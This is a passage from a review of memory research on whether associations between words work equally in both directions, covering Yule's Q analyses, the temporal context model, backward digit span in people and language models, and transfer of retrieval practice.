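To get that result, Kahana assumes that the first word changes how a person understands the second, as when "canoe" makes "bank" mean a riverbank. Suppose the riverbank vector has a similarity of 0.6 to the ordinary vector for "bank". The memory stores "canoe" with the riverbank vector. Later, "canoe" brings back the pair at full strength, while "bank" alone matches only part of the pattern and brings it back at 0.6 of that strength. The weaker signal will fail more often in a memory full of crosstalk.

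The matrix is still symmetric, and the forward answer would be off by the same amount if the test required the ordinary meaning of "bank". But the experimenter scores the spoken word, which is the same for a riverbank and a place for money, so the change of meaning affects the score only in the backward test.

### Equal recall from two links

Mimicry also works the other way, for the reason Wolford gave. The two-link matrix gives equal average recall whenever *p* and *q* are equal on average, even if they are unrelated within any one pair. The dispute is therefore about how strongly *p* and *q* are correlated across pairs, which an experimenter can estimate only by testing the same pair more than once.

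## Does equal recall in both directions mean one link or two?

Equal average recall in both directions is consistent with either one link or two, so in 2002 Kahana tested every pair twice. He found that forward and backward recall of the same pair usually succeeded or failed together. This result contributed much to the tentative consensus in favour of symmetry, but a 2021 reanalysis of the same data reached a different conclusion.

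### Testing each pair twice

In the method of successive tests, people study a list and then take two tests on the same pairs. Each pair then falls into one of four groups, and the experimenter counts the pairs in each:

| | Second test right | Second test wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First test right** | *a* | *b* |
| **First test wrong** | *c* | *d* |

Yule's Q summarises the four counts in one number:

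*Q* = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*)

The product *ad* is large when the two tests agree, and *bc* is large when they disagree. Q is 1 if the tests agree perfectly, 0 if the first result does not help predict the second, and −1 if they always disagree.

For a person who gets half of 100 pairs right in each direction, Q works out as follows:

| | Right on both (*a*) | First only (*b*) | Second only (*c*) | Neither (*d*) | Q |
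|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One two-way link | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| Two independent links | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Something in between | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.88 |

In the last row, Q is close to 1 even though 20 of the 100 pairs changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Small differences between high values of Q can therefore reflect fairly large differences in behaviour.

Q can also be 1 when one test is harder than the other, as long as people pass the harder test only on items they also pass on the easier one. Psychologists had used the method this way to compare recognising a word with recalling it. According to a simple theory, both tasks draw on the same memory strength and recall needs more of it, so Q should be 1. Kahana reports that Q is usually between 0.4 and 0.7, partly because people often fail to recognise words they later recall.

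The two hypotheses make different predictions about Q for recall of pairs. Kahana showed that in the two-link matrix model, the correlation between what a forward test and a backward test retrieve is close to the correlation between the strengths of the two links. This correlation should therefore be near 0 if the links are independent and near 1 if there is only one link. Two tests in the same direction use the same link, so their results should agree closely under either hypothesis.

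### Kahana's experiment

Fifteen students at Brandeis University each studied six lists of 12 noun pairs, such as absence–hollow. A computer showed each pair for two seconds, and the students read it aloud from left to right. In every list, four pairs appeared once, four appeared three times and four appeared five times.

The students then judged whether pairs of 4 × 4 grids matched until they had got 30 right in a row, so that nobody went straight from studying a pair to recalling it. The first test covered all 12 pairs, half of them forward and half backward. After more grids, the students took a second test on the same pairs, half in the same direction as before and half in the opposite direction. In total, each student was tested on 36 pairs twice in the same direction and on 36 pairs once in each direction.

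Repetition helped recall a great deal, and direction made almost no difference on the first test, however often the students had studied a pair.

| Times studied | First test, forward | First test, backward | Second test, forward | Second test, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 33.6% | 38.2% | 36.6% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.4% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| 5 | 73.2% | 71.8% | 77.4% | 73.3% |

Kahana calculated Q in several ways:

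| | Same direction | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the students' own Qs | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| All students' results pooled | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average for pairs studied once | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Comparing the columns shows that switching direction did not make the second result less predictable from the first. If the second test had relied on a different link, the second result should have been less predictable. Pooling the students raises Q because it combines people with good and poor memories, so the first row is the better guide to what happens within one person.

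Kahana also points out that other successive tests rarely give a Q this high. When people learn two partners for the same word, such as stork–baby and stork–lamp, Q for recalling the two partners is close to 0. So the method can detect independent memories, even when they share a word.

Kahana concluded that the results fit either one symmetric association or two highly correlated ones, but not two independent ones. He favoured the single association because it was simpler.

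### What else can make Q high

Two separate links can produce a high Q if something, most obviously attention, affects both of them. Suppose a person attends to 50 of 100 pairs and has a 90% chance of recalling each in either direction, but a 10% chance with the other 50. Suppose also that, within each group, success in one direction is independent of success in the other. On average, 41 pairs will be right on both tests, 9 on the first only, 9 on the second only and 41 on neither. Q is then 0.91, the same as Kahana's value for opposite directions.

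Differences in difficulty between pairs have the same effect, since an easy pair is easy in both directions. Lapses of attention during the test have the opposite effect, because people then miss words they could have recalled.

Kahana therefore relied on the comparison with same-direction tests, which all these influences also affect. He reasoned that variation in attention should matter most for pairs people had seen only once. For those pairs, too, Q was about the same in both conditions.

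The comparison is a sensible safeguard but not very sensitive. In the example above, two tests of the same link would give a Q of 1 if nobody's attention lapsed, so the two-link account predicts a gap of only about 0.09. Lapses could easily hide a gap that small among 15 people. The pooled figures also differ by more than they seem to. If half the answers were right, a Q of 0.99 would mean that about 7 pairs in 100 changed between tests, and a Q of 0.97 about 11. But the students' own averages differ in the other direction, so the experiment gives no clear sign of a gap either way.

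People can also learn from the first test. The students did better on the second test when it ran in the same direction as the first, so answering had evidently changed their memory. If recalling "baby" from "stork" also strengthened the link from "baby" to "stork", the first test would make the results in the two directions agree even if studying the pairs had not.

If the two links were independent, half of the pairs were right in each direction, and every success on the first test guaranteed a success on the second, Q would be 1, but recall would also rise from 50% to 75%. In Kahana's experiment it rose by only about three percentage points, so learning from the test is unlikely to explain the high Q by itself, unless forgetting between the tests offset much of the gain. It could still explain part of the high Q, alongside variation in attention.

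### Replications and an exception

Caplan, Glaholt and McIntosh repeated the comparison with more people in *Linking Associative and Serial List Memory*. In their first experiment, 42 people studied lists of 18 nouns, grouped into either pairs or triples. The words appeared one at a time, so each pair had a first and a second word. Forward and backward recall of pairs were about equal. Q for tests in opposite directions was high, but slightly and significantly lower than for tests in the same direction. A second experiment with 50 people gave the same result, and the paper describes the agreement as "not strictly perfect, but only nearly so".

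Caplan and colleagues also estimated how much of the agreement came from some lists being easier than others. They compared the first test of one pair with the second test of a different pair from the same list. Q was much lower for these mismatched pairs, so differences in list difficulty do not account for the result.

Caplan and colleagues attribute the gap between same-direction and opposite-direction tests to competition from other words rather than to two separate links. In a triple such as stork–baby–lamp, "lamp" was next to "baby" but not next to "stork", so it may interfere more when "baby" is the cue. The result of a test then depends partly on its direction, even if the link between "stork" and "baby" is symmetric. The first experiment supports this account. Of the 1,739 wrong words people gave, 411 were the third word of the triple, and the gap in Q was larger for triples than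 for pairs, where the competition comes from neighbouring pairs and is much weaker.

The gap for pairs also seems to depend on how people study. The lists in the second experiment mixed pairs with triples, and half of the participants knew in advance which kind was coming. For them, the gap was about as large for pairs as for triples. Caplan and colleagues suggest that these participants may have treated pairs more like triples, though it is not obvious why advance notice would have that effect.

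Other studies extended the finding to different kinds of words and to material other than words. Madan, Glaholt and Caplan (2010) varied how common the words were and how easy they were to picture. According to Popov and colleagues, neither property affected the correlation between the two directions. Popov and colleagues also cite two studies by Sommer and colleagues (2007, 2008) that found the same near-perfect correlation when people learned where objects were located.

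The main exception is compound words, which Caplan, Boulton and Gagné tested in 2014. When the direction of recall changed, Q fell much more for compound words than for arbitrary pairs such as brief–tax. This was true whether the parts explain the compound's meaning, as in "rosebud", or not, as in "hogwash". If a high Q shows that people have stored two words as a unit, compounds should have a higher Q than arbitrary pairs, because each compound is already a word.

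Popov and colleagues doubt that the experiment shows much about new associations, since people who already know the word "rosebud" don't need to link its parts and can just remember that it was on the list. "Budrose" is not a word, so the two directions also differ in ways unrelated to the study session. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that a high Q indicates a single stored unit. It suggests instead that symmetry is typical of new, arbitrary associations, and that long use can make an association more directional.

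Even a low Q does not establish that there are two links. In *Interference and the representation of order within associations*, Rehani and Caplan (2011) studied lists in which some words belonged to two pairs. Popov and colleagues report that Q was lower for these lists even when both tests ran in the same direction. The two tests must have used the same link, so the inconsistency probably arose when people had to choose between competing partners.

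### Allowing for what the first test taught

Rizzuto and Kahana used their network model to try to remove the effects of attention and difficulty. Three adjustable numbers describe the model's forward and backward learning probabilities: their average, how much they vary from pair to pair, and the correlation between the two directions. The researchers fitted the model to each person's results separately, so that differences between people could not inflate the correlation.

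The best-fitting correlation was close to 1 for every participant. Rizzuto and Kahana also tried a version of the model that could learn from a successful first test, but it fitted no better, so they based their conclusion on the version without that learning.

Aenugu and Huber found why the extra learning had not helped. When the network learned at full strength from a successful answer, that pair became so dominant that it disrupted the others, and the test did more harm than good. They tried two gentler rules for learning after a correct answer. One updates each connection with some probability, and the other updates every connection by a smaller amount. They also used a measure of fit that better accounts for small differences near 0% and 100%.

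| Model | Average correlation between forward and backward learning | Average misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning from the first test | 0.94 | 9.1 |
| Each connection may be updated | 0.45 | 4.6 |
| Every connection updated slightly | 0.44 | 4.9 |

A correlation of 0.94 means that the forward strength of a pair accounts for about 88% of the variation in its backward strength. At 0.45, it accounts for only about 20%.

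The estimate fell so far because people who were right on the first test were nearly always right on a second test in the same direction, and the original model could fit this only if pairs varied widely in how well people had learned them. A pair recalled correctly once was then probably very strong. But with that much variation, the model predicts too much disagreement between the directions unless forward and backward strengths are closely correlated.

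As an invented example of the trade-off, suppose learning probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.94 between the two directions. Once the forward probability is known, the backward one still varies with a standard deviation of about 0.10. A standard deviation of 0.115 and a correlation of 0.45 leave about the same uncertainty. Learning from the test can also explain the consistent answers, so a model that includes it can fit them without the wide variation or the high correlation.

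Aenugu and Huber's fits show that the earlier estimate depended on an assumption, but they are weaker evidence for the new value. The improved models have four adjustable numbers per person, and Aenugu and Huber list four main features of the data to explain, so a good fit is not surprising. The estimates also come from only 15 people and range from 0 to 1. Participants whose results showed no learning from the first test had correlations near 1, while those who did learn from it had low ones.

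That pattern does not show what the low correlations mean. Both improved models assume that a correct answer strengthens the connections in both directions equally. If real practice mainly strengthens the direction people just used, the models can reproduce this only by lowering their estimate of how symmetric the original learning was. Aenugu and Huber acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the first test caused the asymmetry or exaggerated one that was already there.

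Response times give them some independent support. Aenugu and Huber reanalyzed Kahana's data for pairs that people had recalled correctly on both tests. People answered faster on the second test than on the first when the direction was the same, but not when it had changed. Of the three models, only the one that updates connections at random predicted a significant effect of this kind, but its predictions did not differ reliably from those of the other model that learns from tests.

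The speed result shows that practice has a directional effect even on unrelated pairs. It doesn't show that study has one, and it fits Waugh's suggestion that only the act of answering becomes one-way. Caplan and colleagues measured how well the speed of one correct answer predicted the speed of the next. For pairs, the correlation was not significantly lower when the direction changed.

### Remembering which word came first

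People can also remember which word of a pair came first, and a theory of the link has to account for that. Jeremy Caplan, in *Order-memory and association-memory*, gives the example of knowing whether a name is William James or James William. A person could recall each name equally well from the other and still know which comes first, so symmetric recall does not rule out memory for order.

The standard models predict that people who can retrieve a pair either always know its order or can only guess it. Convolution models don't store order, so they predict guessing. The usual matrix models store the two orders differently, so they predict that people always know the order.

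Caplan and Rehani (2010), in *Order within associations as a test of association-memory models*, tested these predictions with lists in which words belonged to two pairs, such as stork–baby and baby–river. Someone who sees "baby" must then remember the order of the words in each pair to give the right partner. Memory for order fell between poor and nearly perfect, which is a problem for both kinds of model.

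Thomas (2022), in *Accounting for Order and Mental Imagery within Mathematical Models of Association Memory*, asked whether better study would raise memory for order to the level that matrix models predict. Thomas instructed some participants to imagine the two words interacting, which usually improves recall of pairs. This did not improve their ability to tell a pair from its reversal. The relationship between remembering a pair and remembering its order also remained moderate, so people often know that two words went together without being sure which came first.

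Thomas then added order to convolution models in four ways. All four could reproduce moderate memory for order, but only one could also account for recall from lists in which words belong to two pairs. A memory model can therefore be symmetric in recall and still hold some information about order, though few of the obvious ways to build one work.

These findings are evidence against the strictest version of the one-link view, in which the two words blend into a whole that keeps no trace of their order. They give little support to the two-link view, because if people had separate forward and backward links and could use both easily, they would also remember the order easily.

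### Where the debate stands

The hypothesis that forward and backward recall rely on two completely independent links is hard to defend for newly studied pairs of unrelated words. Kahana's data and the replications contradict it, and even Aenugu and Huber's lower estimates of the correlation between the two directions are well above zero on average, although they are zero for some participants. Researchers still disagree about whether there is a single link or two partly correlated ones.

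Recent experiments have added evidence for both positions. Navarro and Wasserman's participants showed symmetry even in networks of pairs where backward associations would have worked against them, but two links formed together would also produce symmetry. Popov and colleagues examined the number of links more directly by alternating forward and backward tests. Practice in one direction helped recall in the other for unrelated pairs but not for related ones.

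For unrelated words, study most plausibly produces an association that works about equally well in both directions, and practice in one direction then makes it less symmetric. Aenugu and Huber could still be right that the asymmetry begins at study, but their estimate comes from 15 people, and the first test affects what the second is supposed to measure. Fitting their models to Caplan and colleagues' data from 92 people would be a useful check, because those people saw each pair only once and the experiments found a small but reliable gap between same-direction and opposite-direction tests.

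## Why are lists, alphabets and digit strings harder to recall backward?

When people study more than two items in a row, recall usually favours the forward direction, though probably for different reasons in different tasks. A word in a list can affect a person's state of mind while they study later words, but not earlier ones. To recall a string of digits backward, people have to reverse the order themselves, and most of their methods are slow.

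### The forward bias in word lists

In free recall, people can report words in any order, but they tend to follow the order of study, moving to the next word in the list about twice as often as to the previous one. Howard and Kahana (2001), in *A Distributed Representation of Temporal Context*, compared six sets of results from experiments by Murdock and his colleagues, which included lists of 20, 30 and 40 words. In all six, people mostly moved to a word near the one they had just recalled, and more often forward than backward.

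The bias does not depend on keeping neighbouring words in mind together. In an earlier experiment by Howard and Kahana, people did 16 seconds of arithmetic between words. The same delay at the end of a list removes much of the usual advantage for the last few words, presumably because people can no longer keep them in mind. Yet after recalling a word, people still tended to recall a neighbouring one, more often the word that followed it in the list than the one before it. This result is hard to explain with SAM, in which two words become linked while they are in the short-term store together.

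Kahana and Caplan also found the bias when the experimenter chose the direction of recall, both with groups of three words and with longer lists. Neighbouring words were better cues than more distant ones, and a combination of words was a better cue than a single neighbour.

*An Account of Associative Learning in Memory Recall* describes a 2005 experiment by Klein, Addis and Kahana in which people's preference for moving forward through lists grew as they learned them over several trials. The paper explains this by proposing that each exposure strengthens the direct links between words unequally in the two directions.

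### A context that drifts

Models that link items directly can reproduce the forward bias, but only if the modeler makes the forward links stronger. SAM and an earlier model by Howard and Kahana both needed a separate forward parameter. Howard and Kahana's temporal context model instead derives the direction of the bias from how a person's mental state changes during study.

The model calls this state the context and represents it as a vector, like the vectors for words. According to Howard, the idea that memory relies on a gradually changing internal state goes back to the 1950s. In most of the older models, the context drifted at random. In the temporal context model, the words themselves make it drift, in three steps:

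1. A word appears and brings back the contexts in which the person has met it before. "Lamp" might bring back a bedside table or a shop. Call this the word's history, *h*.
2. The history mixes with the context that was already there.
3. The model links the word to the new mixture, using outer products, so that the context can later retrieve the word and the word can retrieve the context.

The second step is the drift equation:

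*t*ᵢ = ρ*t*ᵢ₋₁ + β*h*ᵢ

Here *t*ᵢ is the context after word *i*, and *t*ᵢ₋₁ is the context before it. β determines how much a new word changes the context, and ρ determines how much of the old context remains. ρ takes the value that keeps the length of the context vector at 1. If a word's history has nothing in common with the current context, ρ is √(1 − β²), so a β of 0.6 gives a ρ of 0.8.

Because each context contains a weakened copy of the one before, nearby words have similar contexts. The similarity between the contexts of two words *n* places apart is ρⁿ, whichever word came first.

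Recalling a word brings back the context in which the person studied it, *t*ᵢ, and the word's history, *h*ᵢ. The study context resembles the contexts of the words before and after that word equally. The history entered the context only when the word appeared, so it is part of the contexts of later words but not earlier ones. Its match with the context of a word *n* places later is βρⁿ.

Suppose a person studies stork, baby, lamp, river and sugar, one at a time, and has just recalled "lamp". With β at 0.6 and ρ at 0.8, the two parts match the contexts of the other words like this:

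| Word | Place relative to "lamp" | Match with the study context | Match with the history of "lamp" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stork | two before | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| baby | one before | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| river | one after | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1.28 |
| sugar | two after | 0.64 | 0.38 | 1.02 |

"River" therefore gets more support than "baby", although the model has no direct link from "lamp" to either. People can move backward only because of the study context. Without it, "lamp" would not help them recall "baby" or "stork".

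The table gives the two parts equal weight, as Howard and Kahana did in their simulations. One free parameter sets this balance, and another sets how strongly people prefer the best-supported word. The model therefore explains why the bias runs forward, but it does not predict that the next word will be twice as likely as the previous one.

A more serious problem is that the model also predicts better forward than backward recall within a pair when the two words appear one after the other. Caplan and colleagues presented pairs this way and found about equal recall in both directions, and Hato and Kilic found no forward bias within pairs. Kahana and Caplan concluded that memory for pairs and memory for longer sequences involve different associative processes. People may join the two words of a pair into one image and then get from either word to the other without relying on the drifting context,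 but few could do this for a whole list presented at one word per second.

### The alphabet

The alphabet is a poor test of how study order affects recall. People have recited it forward countless times and backward hardly ever, so practice could explain any difference between the two directions. Waugh's participants learned lists in the laboratory and became faster in the direction they practised. The results of Klein, Addis and Kahana also suggest that a much-repeated list should have a strong forward bias.

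Reciting the alphabet backward takes enough effort that *Influences of Cognitive Processing Capacities on Speech Perception in Young Adults* uses it to measure how quickly people process information. Reciting it forward would be a much less useful test, because practice has made it nearly automatic.

Even finding a single neighbouring letter seems to take some searching. Klahr, Chase and Lovelace (1983) explained how long people take to do this with a model of search through the alphabet. Scharroo, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (1994) responded in *Alphabetic Search*, timing people as they looked for the letters that follow or precede a given letter. If people do search, someone who needs the letter before Q may have to start at an earlier letter and run forward until they reach Q. The order of the alphabet would then be easy to use only forward, even though the person knows every letter well.

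### How people say digits backward

Digit span is the longest string of digits that a person can reliably repeat, and psychologists measure it both forward and backward in the widely used Wechsler intelligence tests. Adults average about seven digits forward and five backward, according to the norms cited by de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *How do we perform backward serial recall?*, measured spans for digits and also for locations on a screen:

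| Task | Forward span | Backward span |
|---|---|---|
| Digits heard and spoken | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Digits seen and tapped on a keypad | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Locations seen and tapped | 5.8 | 5.2 |

People don't always recall lists less accurately backward than forward. Norris and colleagues list several studies that found no overall difference and a few in which backward recall was better. One suggestion is that the backward deficit is more likely when the experimenter adjusts the length of the list to find each person's span than when the length is fixed. But in one experiment in *Are forwards and backwards digit recall the same?*, St. Clair-Thompson and Allen (2013) gave everyone seven digits, and people put 84% of them in the right place forward and only 59% backward.

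The oldest explanation, which Conrad proposed in 1965, is that people keep the digits in forward order and run through them again for every answer. To reverse 7–3–9–1, a person silently runs through all four digits and says "one", then runs through the first three and says "nine", and so on. Psychologists call this peeling off. It is laborious, since *n* digits take *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps, or 21 for six digits. Because each run is shorter than the last, each answer should also come faster than the one before.

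Thomas, Milner and Haberlandt (2003), in *Forward and Backward Recall*, found much of this pattern with lists of four to six words. People memorised a list, learned only afterwards which direction to use, and typed their answers. In forward recall, the first word took longest and the rest came at a steady rate. Backward recall was slower overall, and after an initial slowdown people sped up steadily to the end. The researchers concluded that, to recall a list backward, people repeatedly ran through it forward. The initial slowdown also fits this explanation if people could still remember the last word without running through the list.

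Norris and colleagues expected to confirm the explanation with digits but found little support for it. They timed 40 people on 80 or 100 backward lists each, using lists at the limit of each person's span, and analysed only the correct answers. They also asked people how they had done the task. Only three of the 40 both sped up in the expected way and reported that they almost always peeled off digits.

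One of the three took about 17 seconds to say nine digits backward. If this person was peeling off, each silent step took about 0.39 seconds, close to the 0.47 seconds per digit they needed to say a list forward. Norris and colleagues then told four more people to use the strategy. Three of them showed the expected speed-up, but backward span increased for only one. People evidently can use this strategy but rarely choose to.

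Response times alone could not have shown whether people were peeling off. Even if people peeled off perfectly, a straight line, which would mean a constant time per digit, would account for about 95% of the variation in their times for five digits. Changing strategy from list to list would also produce times that average out to nearly a straight line. The case against peeling off therefore depends heavily on people's own reports, and most reported a mixture of methods, such as rehearsing the digits, splitting them into groups and trying to read them from the end. The people in Thomas, Milner and Haberlandt's experiment may have had less choice of method, since they couldn't prepare for a backward test while they studied.

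Digits took longer to recall backward than forward, whatever the method. People spoke a digit about every 0.49 seconds forward and every 0.83 seconds backward. For locations on a screen, the difference was much smaller, with 0.50 seconds forward and 0.55 backward. Norris and colleagues suggest that memory for speech keeps sounds in the order they came, because understanding speech requires it, while memory for places has to support movement in both directions.

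#### What interferes with backward recall

St. Clair-Thompson and Allen looked for the extra work in backward recall by giving people a second task to do at the same time. If both tasks need the same mental resource, performance should suffer. In the second task, a black circle moved around a grid of nine squares. In the easy version, people pressed the key for the circle's current position. In the hard version, they pressed the key for its position two steps earlier, which requires much more attention and control.

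The second task harmed forward and backward recall about equally when people did it while listening to the digits, but it harmed backward recall more when they did it while recalling them. The easy version harmed backward recall about as much as the hard one, so the extra work in backward recall seems to involve visual or spatial processing rather than general mental control. The experiment also suggests that people store the digits in much the same way for both tests and reverse them when they answer.

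Pressing keys is demanding, so St. Clair-Thompson and Allen replaced it with dynamic visual noise, a grid of small black and white squares that flicker at random. People only have to look at the grid, which interferes with mental pictures. The noise made no difference while people were listening. During recall, it impaired backward answers but had no significant effect on forward ones. With seven digits, it mainly impaired recall of those from the start and middle of the string, which people say last in backward recall. People may repeat the last few digits from their fresh memory of the sound, then use a mental picture for the rest.

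Only 11 of the 30 people said they had pictured the digits, and the noise reduced their backward scores from 68% to 60%. The scores of the other 19 fell from 62% to 59%. This difference between the groups is only suggestive, because St. Clair-Thompson and Allen analysed each group separately and the group that pictured the digits was small. But it fits with reports from Norris and colleagues' participants, who described different ways of recalling digits backward.

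This variety is a problem for mathematical models of short-term memory, most of which have a forward direction built in. In Page and Norris's primacy model, for example, earlier items are more active, and recall always takes the most active remaining item, so backward recall has to rely on peeling off. Saint-Aubin, Girard and colleagues point out that changing a model to fit backward recall often worsens its fit to forward recall.

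### Language models with the digits in view

Researchers have given language models the same digit tests, but the digits stay in the prompt, the text the model is reading, while it answers. The tests therefore measure how well a model handles visible text, not what it can retrieve from its weights. The failure to reverse stored facts is a separate problem. A fair human comparison would be someone reading the digits off paper, who could do so in either direction with hardly any mistakes.

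De Langis and colleagues tested six models with publicly released weights, ranging from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used strings of 7, 15, 20, 30 and 50 digits, worded the instructions in 30 different ways, and did not let the models write out any reasoning first. All six repeated even 50 digits forward almost perfectly, but most managed only 11 to 20 backward. The models did better than people in both directions, but their span shrank by more than half when they had to reverse the digits, compared with about 30% for people.

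*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 language models, from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters, on digit strings from an earlier study of people. The models did better than people at recalling long strings forward and worse at recalling short strings backward.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Nine digits forward, strings correct | 32.7% | 75.0% |
| Three digits backward, strings correct | 96.1% | 61.1% |
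| Forward minus backward accuracy, all lengths | 4.7 points | 41.9 points |

The last row exaggerates the contrast because the human test adjusted string length to each person's performance, which keeps accuracy similar in both directions and hides part of the human deficit. The three-digit result is more informative because almost any adult can reverse three digits, while the average model failed on nearly two strings in five, even though the digits were visible in its input.

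A plausible reason that language models have more trouble reversing a string of digits than repeating it is that they get less practice. To repeat a string, a model only has to find the digit it has just written and copy the one that follows. It learns to do this from ordinary text, where names and phrases often recur in the same order. Reversing a string requires it to copy the preceding digit instead, which it rarely has to do when predicting ordinary text.

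The average also gives small models as much weight as large ones. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the gap between forward and backward accuracy averaged only 15 points wider than in people, and it was wider in five of the nine.

Better models have largely closed the gap. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and nine models, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks, including forward and backward digit span. The models scored close to the maximum on all ten tasks. All of them repeated strings of 20 digits, while the people averaged 6.88. Reasoning before answering doesn't fully explain the difference from earlier results, because models that answer directly also did well. Size doesn't fully explain it either, because three of the nine models had only 8 billion parameters.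 The wording of the task may have mattered.

Wang and colleagues wanted to simulate students with models that forget as people do. Telling a model to imitate a person with a limited memory generally changed little. They had more success when they made the model read the material, write at most four short notes and then answer from the notes alone. This brought scores on both forward and backward digit span much closer to human scores, because the models had to retain the digits instead of rereading them.

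## Does training in one direction carry over to the other?

Practice at recalling "baby" from "stork" usually helps people recall "stork" from "baby". The benefit is smaller, and sometimes absent, when people already associate the two words, when they learn items in threes, or when they practise so long that only their speed is still improving. Researchers disagree about whether people learn the backward direction without any training in it, because many experiments seem to have trained it by accident.

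### Related and unrelated words

To find out whether practice carries over, Popov and colleagues repeatedly tested people on the same pairs in alternating directions. In the first experiment, 32 people studied 60 pairs of a person and a place. Half of the pairs were related, such as teacher–classroom, and half were unrelated, such as baker–mountain. Each round tested every pair in one direction, starting with forward and alternating for at least six rounds. After each answer, the screen showed the cue with its correct partner. If the answer was wrong, the pair came up again later in the round until the person got it right.

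The one-link and two-link hypotheses predict different learning curves. If every test strengthens a single two-way link, recall should improve from each round to the next. If each direction has its own link and a test strengthens only the one it uses, a forward round should not help the backward round that follows. Scores would then rise in steps, with rounds one and two level, rounds three and four higher but level with each other, and so on.

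People's performance on unrelated pairs improved in every round, while related pairs showed the stair pattern. The table compares performance in the backward and forward rounds.

| | Accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, unrelated pairs | 10 points higher | 70 ms faster |
| Experiment 1, related pairs | 3 points higher (not significant) | 40 ms slower (not significant) |
| Experiment 2, unrelated pairs | 13 points higher | 118 ms faster |
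| Experiment 2, related pairs | 2 points higher (not significant) | 31 ms faster (not significant) |

The first experiment had a weakness, because some words belonged to two pairs. "Classroom" was paired with both "teacher" and "student", so as a backward cue it could lead participants to recall the wrong person. Popov and colleagues ran a second experiment with 30 people, in which every word belonged to only one pair. The pairs covered 30 kinds of relation, such as bird–flock, instead of only people and places. The stair-like pattern was less steep but still appeared.

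By the third round of the second experiment, people recalled nearly all of the related pairs, which left little room for improvement, but the stair-step pattern was already visible before then. Between the first and second rounds, accuracy rose by 24 points for unrelated pairs and by only 3 for related ones. When the direction returned to forward in the third round, accuracy for related pairs rose by 9 points. The pattern also held for most related pairs, as 93% of them gained less between the first two rounds than the average unrelated pair did.

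Popov and colleagues suggest two reasons why results might differ for related pairs. People may fuse related words into a single unit, as in "schoolteacher", and treat the reversed order as a different unit. Or they may store the relation between the words, which changes with the order. Either explanation fits the experimental results.

A single two-way link could also explain the staircase pattern. Every pair started with a forward test, so backward tests fell in rounds two and four. Suppose each round strengthens the link enough to add 8 points to recall in both directions, but backward recall of related pairs is always 8 points lower. Scores over four rounds might then be 60, 60, 76 and 76, which is the same pattern. Popov and colleagues expect the pattern to stay the same if the first round runs backward, but they did not test this. On the one-link account, that order should give 52,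 68, 68 and 84, with the first rise between rounds one and two.

Still, for the one-link account to be right, the handicap would have to apply only to related pairs and happen to match the gain from practice in both accuracy and speed, in both experiments. One-way practice is the more likely explanation.

Even for related pairs, people did about as well in the first backward round as in the first forward round. So the original study session probably prepared them for both directions, and only the later practice was one-way.

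The result for unrelated pairs seems to conflict with Aenugu and Huber's reanalysis of Kahana's data, in which people answered faster on a second test only if it was in the same direction as the first. One possible reason is that Popov and colleagues showed the whole pair after every answer, which gave people another chance to study it. That may help recall in both directions, even if answering helps only in the direction tested.

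### Recalling compared with restudying

Researchers compare people who practise recalling a pair with people who spend the same time restudying it, to separate the effect of answering from the effect of seeing the pair again. Recalling usually leads to better memory later, which psychologists call the testing effect. *Retrieval practice and verbal-visuospatial transfer* (Hughes and Thomas, 2023) reviews experiments on whether this advantage extends to the direction people did not practise.

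For pairs of ordinary words, training in one direction does carry over to the other. In 2006, Carpenter, Pashler and Vul had people either practise recalling the second word from the first or restudy the pair. When later asked to recall the first word from the second, those who had practised recalling did better by 14% in one experiment and 9% in another. Rickard and Pan found in 2020 that the advantage was equal in both directions after a day but larger in the practised direction after a week.

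This question has some practical importance for learning foreign vocabulary. An English speaker learning French can practise by seeing "maison" and saying "house", or the reverse. Saying "maison" is probably harder, because the learner has to produce an unfamiliar word, as with nonsense syllables.

Barenberg and colleagues tested native German speakers on German–English word pairs in 2021. Some practised producing the English word from the German one, and others restudied the pairs. When later given the English words and asked for the German, those who had practised got 62% right and those who had restudied got 54%. The experiment shows that practice at producing foreign words also helps people understand them. It doesn't show whether practice at understanding them helps people produce them, which is what matters to someone who mostly learns by reading.

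Vaughn and Rawson had people practise Lithuanian–English pairs until they had recalled each one correctly between one and five times. The more times people had recalled the pairs correctly, the better they did two days later, both forward and backward. With pairs of English words, though, Vaughn and Rawson found that less of the benefit carried over to the other direction as people practised to a higher standard.

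Hughes and Thomas report that the advantage shrinks or disappears for sets of three words, facts with several parts, and terms paired with their definitions. Terms and definitions are the closest of these to the sentences in reversal-curse experiments, which link a name to a description. They are also related in meaning, like the pairs for which Popov and colleagues found that practice helped only in the practiced direction.

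Hughes and Thomas's own experiments paired the names of molecules with diagrams of their structure. People copied each pair by hand, then either copied it three more times or took three recall tests with feedback. In the first two experiments, practice at drawing the diagram from the name did not help people recall the name from the diagram any more than copying did, and the same was true in reverse. In a third experiment, the molecules belonged to categories with rules that people could work out from the examples. Recall practice then also helped in the direction people had not practiced. Hughes and Thomas had predicted that knowledge connecting a name with a diagram would make recall easier in both directions.

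These comparisons measure the extra benefit of recalling a pair over restudying it. When that benefit doesn't carry over, people can still answer the backward question, but no better than if they had reread the pair.

### Threes and sums

In a 2016 study by Pan and colleagues, students saw 36 word triplets, such as gift–rose–wine, for eight seconds each and tried to picture the three things together. They then restudied half of the triplets. For the other half, they saw two of the words, typed the third, and saw the correct answer. A week later, they had to recall each word of every triplet from the other two.

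Students did much better on the exact questions they had practised than on questions about triplets they had restudied. But when they had to recall "gift" from "rose" and "wine", having practised recalling "wine" from "gift" and "rose" helped little or no more than restudying the triplet.

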